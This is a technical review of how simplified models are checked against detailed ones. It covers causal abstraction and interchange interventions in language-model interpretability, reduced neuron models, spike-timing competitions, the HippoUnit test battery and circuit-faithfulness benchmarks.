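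Three possible shapes in four positions give only 81 inputs, so a computer can check every case. The largest group of tests sets both variables at once, using values from two other inputs, which gives $81^3$ or 531,441 combinations. The two sides of the equation agreed every time. Nobody can check a language model this thoroughly, so researchers test a sample of interventions instead.

### From exact transformations to neural networks

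Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the condition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) under the name "exact transformation". They wanted to know when two models can both be correct causal descriptions of the same system. They gave no criterion for choosing among the transformations that satisfy the condition, and this has since become a serious problem for interpretability.

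Their models included probabilities to allow for random outside influences. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019), Beckers and Halpern criticised the definition, apparently because a convenient choice of probabilities can hide differences between two models. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) avoids this by requiring consistency regardless of the probabilities. Beckers and Halpern also introduced constructive abstraction and gave examples of exact transformations that aren't constructive abstractions.

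Geiger and colleagues adapted the theory to neural networks. They left out probabilities, because a trained network's input determines its activations. They also allowed several variables to be spread across the same set of neurons, which separate clusters of neurons cannot represent. To do this, they first described a layer in new coordinates, without losing information, and then grouped those coordinates into clusters.

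Real networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so Geiger and colleagues added a graded version. A researcher chooses how to measure the distance between the equation's two sides and how often to sample each intervention, then reports the average distance, or some other summary, as a causal abstraction error.

### Swapping values between inputs

A researcher could set an activation to any number, but the network would never produce most of those numbers, and nothing in the causal model would correspond to them. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by using only values that the network produces for some input. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations at a chosen site. They then run it on another input, the base, and replace the activations at that site with the recorded ones. They make the same swap in the causal model and compare the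 two outputs.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and one site stores $a+b$. With the base input (1, 2, 3), the network normally outputs 6. With the source input (4, 5, 7), the site holds 9. Putting this 9 into the base run gives $9+3=12$.

A causal model in which the site stores $a+b$ also predicts 12. An incorrect model in which the site stores $b+c$ predicts 13, because its stored value for the source is 12 and the base's $a$ is then added. The two models give the same output for every ordinary input but predict different outputs for this swap.

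Other swaps are less informative. The table keeps the base at (1, 2, 3) and changes the source.

| Source | Network after the swap | Prediction if the site stores $a+b$ | Prediction if the site stores $b+c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (1, 5, 3) | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output. If all the numbers in both inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, the correct causal model scores 100 per cent and the incorrect one scores 6.7 per cent. But if the source and base differ only in $b$, the incorrect model also scores 100 per cent. A reported score therefore means little unless readers know how the researchers chose the input pairs. Readers also need to know the score expected from guessing, which is about 50 per cent when the answer is yes or no and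 both are equally common.

Another limit is that the score compares only outputs, so a perfect score at the mapped sites doesn't rule out that the network also uses activations outside the mapping. Those activations need separate tests.

### Searching for the right combination of activations

A network might not store the variable a researcher is looking for in any single unit. Suppose one unit in the adding network holds $p=(a+b)+c$, another holds $q=(a+b)-c$, and the output is $p$. For the base input (1, 2, 3), $p$ is 6 and $q$ is 0. For the source input (4, 5, 7), they are 16 and 2. Swapping $p$ alone gives an output of 16, and swapping $q$ alone leaves it at 6, so neither swap gives the 12 that the correct causal model predicts.

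The network does store $a+b$, but in a combination of the two units. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives

$$z_1=\frac{p+q}{\sqrt2}=\sqrt2\,(a+b),\qquad z_2=\frac{p-q}{\sqrt2}=\sqrt2\,c$$

If the researcher takes $z_1$ from the source and $z_2$ from the base, then rotates back, $p$ becomes $(18+6)/2=12$, as it should. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) gives the same steps for this kind of intervention: rotating both sets of activations, swapping the coordinates assigned to the variable, and rotating back before the network continues.

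In a real layer with thousands of units, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search finds one by training. The researcher decides how many of the rotated coordinates each variable will get and collects many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, the causal model supplies the output the swap should produce. The search then adjusts the rotation, keeping the network's weights fixed, until the network's outputs after the swaps match those predictions as closely as possible. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

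The method has found structure that simpler searches missed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that learned the task with two pairs of objects through ordinary training. Researchers could not match the two intermediate variables to separate sets of its neurons, but they could after rotating the network's activations.

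However, the search optimises the mapping for the same kind of result that later counts as evidence. A rotation limits how much this optimisation can improve the result, but a more powerful mapping may impose almost no limit.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

A small change to the adding network shows the danger. Suppose its layer has three units, which hold $u=a+b$, $v=b$ and $w=c$, and the output is $u+w$. The network adds $a$ and $b$ first, then $c$, and never uses $v$ after this layer.

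Someone who believes that the network adds $b$ and $c$ first could choose the coordinates $v+w$, $u-v$ and $v$. For the base, these are 5, 1 and 2. For the source, the first coordinate is 12. Replacing the base's 5 with 12 and converting back leaves $u$ at 3 and $v$ at 2 but changes $w$ to 10, so the network outputs 13. The incorrect causal model predicts the same output, and the match holds for every pair of inputs. The mapping succeeds because it sets $w$ using information about $b$ that the network ignores.

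Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is general. If researchers may use any mapping that can be undone, however complicated, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it, as tested by interchange interventions. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
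- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

The second assumption allows the mapping to recover the network's input from its activations, and the third allows it to set activations that produce whatever output the algorithm predicts. The mapping can therefore act as a huge lookup table. Sutter and colleagues argue that language models come close to meeting these assumptions, and prove that untrained ones almost certainly satisfy the second if rounding errors are ignored.

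The theorem shows only that such a mapping exists. A search might never find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They compared three kinds of mapping: one that assigns individual neurons to variables, one that rotates the layer, and one that passes the layer through a reversible neural network.

The first task was to compare two pairs, using a small three-layer network. When the mapping was a rotation, accuracy for the causal model with two intermediate variables fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer stored those variables there in a usable form. When the mapping was the reversible network, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. It exceeded 80 per cent even in the first layer of untrained networks with random weights.

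Their second task was choosing the right name in a sentence about giving. They used models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models saved at many stages of training. The causal model had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. The two smallest language models never learned the task, yet the reversible mapping matched this causal model to untrained networks of every size with 100 per cent accuracy. The largest began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect at every stage of training.

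These perfect scores can't apply to every possible swap, because when the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and an untrained network gives its usual wrong answer. Checking the network's ordinary accuracy is an easy way to catch such cases, but it doesn't help with a network that performs the task by a different method from the causal model's.

### Limiting the mapping

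The obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings, usually only rotations. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of rotations followed the largest Pythia model's progress on the task much more closely than the accuracy of nonlinear mappings did, and came near 100 per cent only once the model was fully trained. A rotation also could not have produced the false result in the three-unit adding network. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

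Whether this limit is justified depends on how networks store information. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear codes. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear storage strong. If they are right, researchers will miss some real variables if they allow only rotations, but will find variables that aren't there if they allow any transformation. Sutter and colleagues offer no principled way to balance these errors, and point out that researchers had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be and didn't resolve it.

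Geiger, Harding and Icard reply differently, comparing the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Putnam and Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. They accept this conclusion for a minimal sense of "carries out", since even a contrived mapping lets people control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. But they argue that some of these mappings explain nothing. A good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs or after more training, and a mapping that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to do so.

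They support this by saying that Sutter and colleagues found the contrived mappings very hard to learn. This was true of only one of the algorithms tested, which copies the first object and then calculates the answer in one step. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every mapping, and further experiments suggested that the reversible network was too small. For the other algorithms described above, the search found highly accurate mappings.

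A mapping is better supported if it also works on names it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, accuracy was low, although the same kind of mapping did well on unseen sentences with familiar names. The mapping had presumably learned facts about particular names instead of how the network records their order. Ordinary held-out data is therefore too easy a test, and researchers should use inputs that differ from the training set in some respect that the causal model treats as irrelevant.

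### Linear mappings can also mislead

Even a linear mapping can produce a variable that the network doesn't have, as the three-unit example showed. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found this in language models. They began with a rule that no competent model of English should follow: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". A model may have one direction in its activations that separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A mapping can link the two, so that swapping in a feminine subject pushes the model towards a plural verb. Gender then seems to control the verb, although the model itself doesn't connect them.

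They proved that a reversible linear mapping can do this whenever the first direction separates the two groups cleanly enough relative to the push needed along the second. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter assumptions.

Their second case is more worrying than the rule about gender, which nobody would propose as a real mechanism. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and the benchmark *MIB* includes this carried digit as a variable that a language model might plausibly use. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, gets over 99 per cent of such sums right, but rotations had failed to find the carried digit in it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore rotated the layer and then applied a general linear map to just two of the new coordinates, which was enough for swaps to work. For example, taking the carried digit from a sum with no carry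 should change the model's answer to 27 plus 64 from 91 to 81.

To see how the mapping did this, they moved the model's activations to many points on the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but all lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. Moving along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. The mapping had combined a direction that identifies carries with an unrelated one that shifts the answer.

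When they removed both coordinates, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. Removing random pairs of coordinates left accuracy at about 99.1 per cent. This is good evidence that the model hardly relies on the supposed carry variable, although they concede that other parts of the network may have compensated. They also ran the analysis on ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does perform. Singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, so the same direction both encoded the subject's grammatical number and controlled the verb.

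Some researchers dispute how bad such cases are. Makelov and colleagues earlier described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap combines a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a faithful variable may partly overlap with directions that have no effect, so using them isn't a mistake in itself. The carry case is harder to defend this way because the two directions are at right angles and the model can add without them.

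Reporting a high score and a linear mapping is therefore not enough. Researchers should also choose the type of mapping before seeing the results and check that the activations the network produces by itself already lie where the causal model implies. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies the related problem of which changes of coordinates are guaranteed to preserve a causal abstraction that is already known to hold. Researchers still have to establish that first abstraction some other way.

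### How location limits the mapping in neuron models

The consistency condition also applies to reduced neuron models. For Rall's two identical sister branches, $\tau$ can keep the voltages in the trunk and soma and average the voltages in the sisters. In a passive cell, injecting a current into one sister, letting the voltages settle and applying $\tau$ gives the same result as injecting that current at the same distance along the cylinder. The cylinder therefore satisfies the condition exactly for injected currents. But it has no intervention that matches holding one sister's voltage fixed, because its voltage represents both sisters.

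Adjusting the reduced model cannot fix every failure of this condition. When Neuron_Reduce moves scattered and clustered synapses to the same point on its cylinder, $\omega$ maps two different interventions to the same one. If the detailed model's soma responds to them differently, the equation fails no matter which channels the modeller gives the cylinder.

A neuroscientist has much less freedom than an interpretability researcher to choose a convenient mapping. Every voltage in the detailed model is the voltage at a specific location on the neuron, and a current injected there spreads along the dendrite according to known equations. The soma in the reduced model must correspond to the soma in the detailed one. A mapping that defined the "soma voltage" as a combination of voltages in distant branches might fit some simulations, but it would contradict the anatomy, and an electrode in the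 soma would not measure it. Amsalem and colleagues used each synapse's resistance to calculate where to place it in the reduced model, without training the placement to make the two models' spikes agree.

Modellers still have to choose how to combine channels from merged branches, and FitzHugh's recovery variable represents two processes. The constraint also disappears when an artificial network is compared with a brain area, because a unit in the network has no location in the brain. Neuroscientists commonly fit a linear map between the two, as Cao and Yamins suggest. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others needlessly restrictive, much as in interpretability.

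### Finding cognitive states in a worm

Researchers have also used causal abstraction to simplify recordings from a living nervous system. Grosse-Wentrup, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-cognitive multilevel causal modeling*, studied the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. They define a cognitive state as a group of patterns of neural activity that are interchangeable in their effects. If $X_t$ is the activity of all the neurons at time $t$, $B_t$ is the behaviour and $\tau$ assigns each pattern to a cognitive state, then any two patterns $x_1$ and $x_2$ with the same cognitive state must satisfy

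$$P\bigl(B_t=b\mid do(X_t=x_1)\bigr)=P\bigl(B_t=b\mid do(X_t=x_2)\bigr)$$

for every behaviour $b$. The term $do(X_t=x_1)$ means that an experimenter forces the neurons into pattern $x_1$. This requirement is behavioural causal consistency. Dynamical causal consistency is the same requirement with the next cognitive state in place of the behaviour.

For example, suppose there are four activity patterns. Two lead to moving, feeding and resting with one set of probabilities, and the other two share a different set. Two cognitive states, perhaps "foraging" and "recuperating", are then enough to predict behaviour. These states are also dynamically consistent only if both patterns within a state have the same probability of leading to each state next.

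The data came from an earlier study of five worms, with 107 to 131 neurons recorded in each for 18 minutes, about 2.85 times a second. The worms couldn't move, so the earlier study had inferred what each would have been doing from a few neurons whose link with movement was already known. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues analysed the recordings in three steps:

1. They trained simple classifiers to predict the behaviour label from the other neurons. The classifiers were right 92.2 per cent of the time on average.
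2. They grouped moments with similar predicted probabilities into between 2 and 20 clusters, and treated each cluster as a cognitive state.
3. They tested whether the previous state helped to predict the next one once the current state was known. If it did, the current state was missing something relevant and the model was not dynamically consistent.

They found no significant evidence of such missing information with 3 to 19 states. In one of the worms, even three states revealed two main cycles of activity that the behaviour labels had obscured. In the first, a long backward movement led to a turn towards the belly, then slowing and another reversal. This matches the repeated turning that biologists call a pirouette. In the second, a turn towards the back led to a long run forwards. "Slowing" occurred in both cycles, but with different neural activity and consequences. All five worms showed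 both cycles, though separating them took four states in some worms.

The model also suggests how the worm chooses a turn. While moving backwards, that worm switched between two cognitive states. A turn towards the belly followed in 3.04 per cent of transitions from one state, about 18 times the 0.17 per cent from the other. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues subtracted the average neural activity in one state from that in the other to obtain a pattern of stimulation that should make the turn more likely.

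Nobody stimulated neurons in these recordings, however, so the classifiers show only which activity accompanies a behaviour. An unrecorded neuron could be driving both. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues therefore claim only observational consistency for behaviour. The behaviour labels were based on neural activity, although the classifiers did not use the neurons that defined them. The 92.2 per cent accuracy is probably also somewhat inflated, because the researchers split the recordings at random and neighbouring moments, a third of a second apart, are very similar.

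They do claim dynamical causal consistency, but the evidence for it is weak. Their test found no missing information, which, as they acknowledge, doesn't prove that there is none. For each worm and number of states, they also ran the clustering 100 times and kept the run with the least evidence against consistency. This resembles the flexible-mapping problem, because they chose the mapping partly for how well it passed the test. Nearly every number of states passed, so the test hardly narrows down which cognitive states the worm has.

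Experiments could settle much of this. According to a theorem that Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues cite, researchers can almost always obtain causal states by merging some of the observational ones. They would then need about one intervention per cognitive state, instead of one for every pattern of neural activity. They could start by applying the predicted stimulation to a freely moving worm during a reversal and counting its turns.

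## Comparing outputs

Researchers test behavioural equivalence by running two models on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. The score depends on how similar the models are, but also on how researchers account for chance matches, outputs that vary from run to run, and errors that cancel in an average.

### Counting matching spikes

A neuron's main output is a series of spikes. Scoring a model by the share of moments at which it correctly spikes or stays silent has the same weakness as counting agreement on whisker touches, because a model that never fires can score well. If a cell spikes 100 times in a 10-second recording, the spikes fill only 2 per cent of the 5,000 two-millisecond bins, so a silent model is 98 per cent accurate.

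The spike coincidence factor avoids this by counting matched spikes instead of matched moments. A model spike counts as a match if it falls within a chosen time $\Delta$ of a recorded spike that has no other match. Naud and Gerstner (2012), in *Can We Predict Every Spike?*, give the formula as

$$\Gamma=\frac{N_{\text{match}}-N_{\text{chance}}}{\frac12\left(1-N_{\text{chance}}/N_{\text{cell}}\right)(N_{\text{cell}}+N_{\text{model}})},\qquad N_{\text{chance}}=\frac{2\Delta\,N_{\text{cell}}N_{\text{model}}}{T}$$

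$N_{\text{cell}}$ and $N_{\text{model}}$ are the numbers of spikes in the two series, and $T$ is the length of the recording. $N_{\text{chance}}$ is the expected number of matches for a model that fires at random at the same average rate. A perfect model scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.

If the cell and the model each fire 100 spikes in 10 seconds, the window is 2 milliseconds and 70 spikes match, then

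$$N_{\text{chance}}=\frac{2\times0.002\times100\times100}{10}=4,\qquad \Gamma=\frac{70-4}{\frac12\times0.96\times200}\approx0.69$$

The silent model now scores 0. Extra spikes also lower the score. A model scores only 0.67 if it matches all 100 of the cell's spikes but adds 100 others.

The score can depend heavily on the window. If every model spike came 3 milliseconds late, the score would be about 0 with a 2-millisecond window and 1 with a 4-millisecond window. In practice, a model's timing errors vary more than this. Naud and Gerstner report that the score hardly changes for windows between roughly 2 and 15 milliseconds, depending on the cell and the experiment.

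### Allowing for random variation in the cell

When a living cell receives the same input repeatedly, some spikes recur at the same moment in every trial, while others shift or disappear. No model can predict this random variation, so a coincidence factor of 0.69 may be poor for one cell and excellent for another.

Neuroscientists therefore repeat the input, calculate the coincidence factor between pairs of the cell's responses, and divide the model's score by the result. If pairs of the cell's responses typically score 0.80, the model's 0.69 becomes 0.86. Naud and Gerstner interpret this ratio as the fraction of predictable spikes that the model predicts.

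Naud, Bathellier and Gerstner (2014), in *Spike-timing prediction in cortical neurons with active dendrites*, used the method to test a two-compartment model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell. They injected fluctuating currents into the soma and the apical dendrite at the same time, fitted the model to the first 36 seconds of data and tested it on the next 36. The model scored 0.50. The cell's own responses scored 0.68 when compared across trials, so the model captured about 74 per cent of what was predictable. A control model with a passive dendrite scored 0.36, or 53 per cent. The dendrite's active response therefore matters for this input, although two compartments are enough to represent much of it. These figures come from seven successive trials, which the researchers chose from 20 because the cell was especially reliable in them.

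The cell's reliability is not a strict upper limit on the score. Suppose a cell has many well-separated moments at which it fires with a probability of 0.8, independently in each trial. Ignoring chance matches, two trials score 0.8 against each other. A model with the correct probabilities also scores 0.8, giving a ratio of 1. But a model that fires at every one of these moments scores

$$\frac{0.8}{\frac12(0.8+1)}\approx0.89$$

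which gives a ratio of 1.11. The second model is wrong about the cell's randomness and still gets the better score. Naud and Gerstner acknowledge that the ratio favours models without randomness. If the variability itself matters, they suggest comparing how the firing rate changes over time, averaged over trials, though this has a bias of its own when there are few trials.

Most detailed neuron models have no random element, so running one twice on the same input gives the same spikes. The Neuron_Reduce version of the layer 5 cell failed to match about a fifth of the spikes, and because the detailed model would have matched itself exactly, all of that error came from the reduction.

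### The spike-prediction competition

*The quantitative single-neuron modeling competition* (Jolivet, Schürmann and colleagues, 2008) describes a yearly contest to predict the spikes of real cells. The organisers injected the same fluctuating current several times into a cell from rat cortex. They published all of the current, but the cell's responses to only part of it. Entrants predicted the spike times for the rest, and the organisers scored the predictions against the withheld responses.

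In 2008 the organisers replaced the fixed current with fluctuating conductances, so that the current depended on the cell's voltage, as it does at a synapse. In 2009 the current imitated input from six groups of cells whose firing rates kept changing. Entrants received 38 seconds of responses and had to predict the next 22. The table gives scores as percentages of the cell's own reliability.

| Year | Cell | Input to | Best entry | Plain integrate-and-fire model |
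|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Pyramidal | Soma | 72 | – |
| 2008 | Layer 5 pyramidal | Soma | 91.4 | 48.2 |
| 2009 | Layer 5 pyramidal | Soma | 76.2 | 38 |
| 2009 | Fast-spiking interneuron | Soma | About 100 | – |
| 2009 | Layer 5 pyramidal | Soma and dendrite | 83.8 | – |

The figure in the third row is uncertain, because Naud and Gerstner also give it as 71.6 in the same chapter. In *How good are neuron models*, Gerstner and Naud (2009) report that the winner correctly predicted 59.6 per cent of that cell's spike times, a figure they apparently did not scale for reliability.

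The 2009 winner for the pyramidal cell was an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold. Each spike raises the threshold by the sum of three jumps, which decay with time constants of 10, 50 and 200 milliseconds. The entrants fixed these time constants in advance and fitted only the sizes of the jumps, so the model had fewer free parameters than any other in the competition. Unlike the plain integrate-and-fire model, it is harder to excite just after a spike and after a burst of activity. In every year, models with some form of this adaptation did better than models without it.

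Some of the smaller differences between entries mean little. Two models shared first place in 2008 because their scores, 91.4 and 89.9, differed by much less than the uncertainty of about 6 or 7 points. One of the two used different parameters for each test input, which Jolivet and colleagues say is why it did slightly better than a similar model that used the same parameters for every input.

The competition showed that an abstract model can predict spikes very well, but not that it predicts them better than a detailed model. According to Gerstner and Naud, nobody entered a detailed biophysical model in 2009, perhaps because such models are hard to fit. Naud and Gerstner later reported that a detailed model submitted after the deadline would have ranked third. Detailed models can also predict the effects of temperature or of a drug that blocks a channel, which threshold models cannot do.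 The contest scored models only on how well they predicted normal firing, so the winners' scores are not evidence about the cell's channels.

### A test battery for hippocampal cells

Besides spike times, modellers compare voltages, spike shapes and the spread of signals along dendrites. They often choose the few measurements that their model was built to reproduce. In *HippoUnit*, Sáray, Rössert and colleagues (2021) counted 131 models related to the pyramidal cells of CA1, a part of the hippocampus, in one public database. Often nobody knew how these models would behave outside the study that introduced them.

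HippoUnit is a set of automatic tests that anyone can run on such a model. The tests cover:

- voltages and spikes at the soma when current enters there
- depolarization block, in which a strong current makes the cell stop firing and stay at a raised voltage
- the loss of a synaptic signal on its way to the soma
- the spread of spikes from the soma back into the dendrites
- the way thin side branches combine their inputs

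For most measurements, the error is the distance between the model and the average real cell, in standard deviations:

$$z=\frac{|x_{\text{model}}-\bar x_{\text{cells}}|}{s_{\text{cells}}}$$

A test's final score is usually the average of these errors, so a lower score counts as better. If a measurement follows a bell curve, real cells have an average error of about 0.8. A model that scores 0.2 is closer to the average than most real cells are, but that doesn't make it more realistic than a model that scores 0.8.

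*A new reduced-morphology model for CA1 pyramidal cells* (2021) applied the battery to reduced models for the first time. It compared a new reduced model with three older ones and with the full-tree model whose channels the new model used. The reduced models ran 2 to 7 times faster than the full one. The new model had the lowest average error across all the tests, slightly lower than the full model's.

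For depolarization block, the new model scored 1.6 and the full model 2.4, while the three older reduced models never entered the block. The 1.6 is still a loose fit, because the new model needed 1.2 nanoamperes to enter the block, twice the average for real cells. The score is acceptable largely because real cells vary so much.

A more serious limitation is that the modellers tuned the new model by hand until it scored below 2 on every test. Because the tests were part of the fitting procedure, the scores don't show how the model would do on other measurements. The older models weren't tuned to these tests, so their worse scores are weak evidence of whether they suit their original purposes. A more informative result is that the three older reduced models' errors fell markedly when the modellers gave them the new model's channels. This suggests that the choice of channels mattered more than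 the exact shape of the simplified tree.

Averaging hides two further problems. First, a model can lack the part that a test examines. One older model had no side branches, so it received no score for combining inputs there. An average over the remaining tests would ignore that gap. Second, real cells can fall into separate groups. In some CA1 cells, a spike loses 25 to 45 per cent of its height as it travels back along the main dendrite, and in others it loses 70 to 85 per cent. A model with a loss of 57 per cent would be near the overall average but unlike either group. The 2021 study therefore scored each model against the two groups separately.

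The measure can also determine which reduction looks best. An, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Coding Capacity of Purkinje Cells With Different Schemes of Morphological Reduction*, applied four methods of merging branches to detailed models of ten cerebellar cells from guinea pigs, mice and rats. All four did well at reproducing the detailed models' intervals between spikes and patterns of regular and irregular firing. Their firing rates differed slightly with low-frequency input but considerably with high-frequency input. Performance also varied between cells and species. An and colleagues prefer the method that preserves the dendrites' volume because it gave the best overall balance, but they advise modellers to choose according to their research question.

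### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit faithfulness score draws heavily on *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". Their circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

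A language model gives each candidate next word a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the network's average was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them. The circuit's average differed by 0.46, so it achieved 87 per cent of the network's performance. Unlike many later scores, this percentage doesn't subtract a baseline for a network with everything overwritten.

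Wang and colleagues realised that a circuit can score well while leaving out much of what the network uses. Suppose a network has two identical circuits that work in parallel, either of which is enough for the task. Each reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but neither is the whole mechanism. They therefore proposed a second criterion, completeness. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the network and $C$ the circuit, then for every set $K$ of the circuit's components

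$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. Removing the same components from the circuit and from the network should leave the two performing alike. In the example, removing the whole of the first circuit leaves nothing of $C$, but the network still performs the task using the second.

The third criterion, minimality, excludes components that do nothing. For each component $v$, there should be some set $K$ of the others for which

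$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is necessary because a backup component may have no effect until the component it backs up is gone.

Every head in the circuit passed the minimality test with an effect of at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference, which is a weak requirement. Completeness was harder to test because a set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups of heads with the same role, and subsets found by searching for the largest difference. The circuit did well on the first two kinds, but on the third the difference reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the network's original performance.

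They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's score. Its average output was 0.1 from the network's, closer than the full circuit's 0.46, but tests on random subsets and whole groups of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. Someone choosing between the two circuits by average output would therefore have picked the worse account of the network.

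Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the network would fail. If the network finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, it should make more errors when the other name is repeated too. When they added a sentence repeating the other name, the network rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the added sentence repeated the name that was already repeated. This supports the idea that the network detects duplicates, but it is weaker evidence for the particular 26 heads in the circuit because, as Wang and colleagues concede, someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

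### Errors that cancel

An average logit difference can be exactly right even if the circuit is wrong on every prompt. The table shows an invented example with two prompts.

| | Network | Circuit | Circuit ÷ network | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Second prompt | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 1.25 | 2 |

The averages match, so a score that compares them is 100 per cent. But the network is more confident on the first prompt and the circuit is more confident on the second, so someone using the circuit to explain why the network is more confident on the first would be wrong.

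One alternative is to calculate a score for each prompt and average them. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) does this, subtracting a baseline for each prompt, and accepts the smallest circuit whose average reaches 85 per cent. The ratios in the table average 1.25, which at least shows that there is a problem. But ratios above and below 1 can cancel too. If the circuit's second value were 3 instead of 4, the ratios would be 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1. Ratios also become unstable when the network's own preference is close to the baseline, because the denominator is then near zero.

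The average size of the error, in the last column, cannot cancel. The same is true of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is never negative. *MechRL* (2026) turns it into a score that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a circuit with no connections:

$$f=1-\frac{D_{\text{circuit}}}{D_{\text{empty}}}$$

Researchers can also count how often the circuit and the network give the same answer. Geng and colleagues found that the published indirect-object circuit agreed with the network on 99 per cent of new prompts. Agreement is easy to understand but coarse. In the table, the circuit prefers the right answer both times, so agreement is perfect. Conversely, a change in the logit difference from 0.1 to −0.1 is tiny but reverses the answer. Researchers who report both agreement and the size of the errors can tell these cases apart.

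Even a measure without cancellation can hide a few bad failures among many good results. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) therefore searched for the prompts on which circuits did worst. In one prompt, a Python function had parameters called "context", "user" and "tag", and its documentation had already described the first two. The network correctly predicted "tag", but the circuit predicted "result", an earlier parameter, and "tag" was not among its three most likely answers.

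### Circuit benchmarks

A benchmark gives different methods the same tasks and scores, as the spike competition did for neuron models. *MIB*, which appeared in April 2025, covers four tasks and five language models. Because circuits can be of any size, researchers submit several or rank all of a network's components, and the benchmark plots the circuit faithfulness score $f$ against the share $k$ of the network that the circuit keeps. Its two summary measures, one of performance and one of distance from the network, are both areas on this plot:

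$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1|1-f(k)|\,dk$$

If $f$ is 0.6 over half the range and 1.4 over the other half, the first area is 1.0, the same as for a circuit that matches the network at every size. The second area is 0.4 instead of 0, so it distinguishes the two circuits. But $f$ still compares averages over prompts, so the circuit in the earlier table would get a perfect score on both measures.

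*MIB* found that the best methods for locating circuits either estimate each component's effect on the output or train a mask to decide which components to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a later competition on the same benchmark made further gains by combining several methods and by discarding components whose effects were unstable. In a separate track on locating causal variables, nonlinear methods brought substantial improvements. Those gains warrant more caution, because a flexible nonlinear mapping can find a variable that the network doesn't use.

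Benchmarks from 2026 have added other measures. *Slaying the Hydra* uses a score called "kill" to measure how much the network relies on the circuit. Researchers overwrite the circuit and leave the rest of the network alone, and the score is 1 when this does as much damage as overwriting every component under study. *CircuitKIT* evaluates circuits in six ways, including whether the search finds the same circuit in different samples of the data and whether the circuit's score carries over to another setting. It uses several measures because changing the method of overwriting can change a single score enough to reverse the ranking of search methods.

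Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seven earlier studies each used a different procedure, so their scores were not directly comparable. A benchmark fixes this by imposing one procedure, but that procedure can still give the wrong circuit a higher score. Geng and colleagues found this when they compared the results of automatic searches. They also made equally large circuits without any search, by swapping components in and out of published ones. On four language-model tasks, the higher-scoring circuit still agreed with the network less often in 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of pairs. A better search cannot correct these mistakes, because they come from the score.

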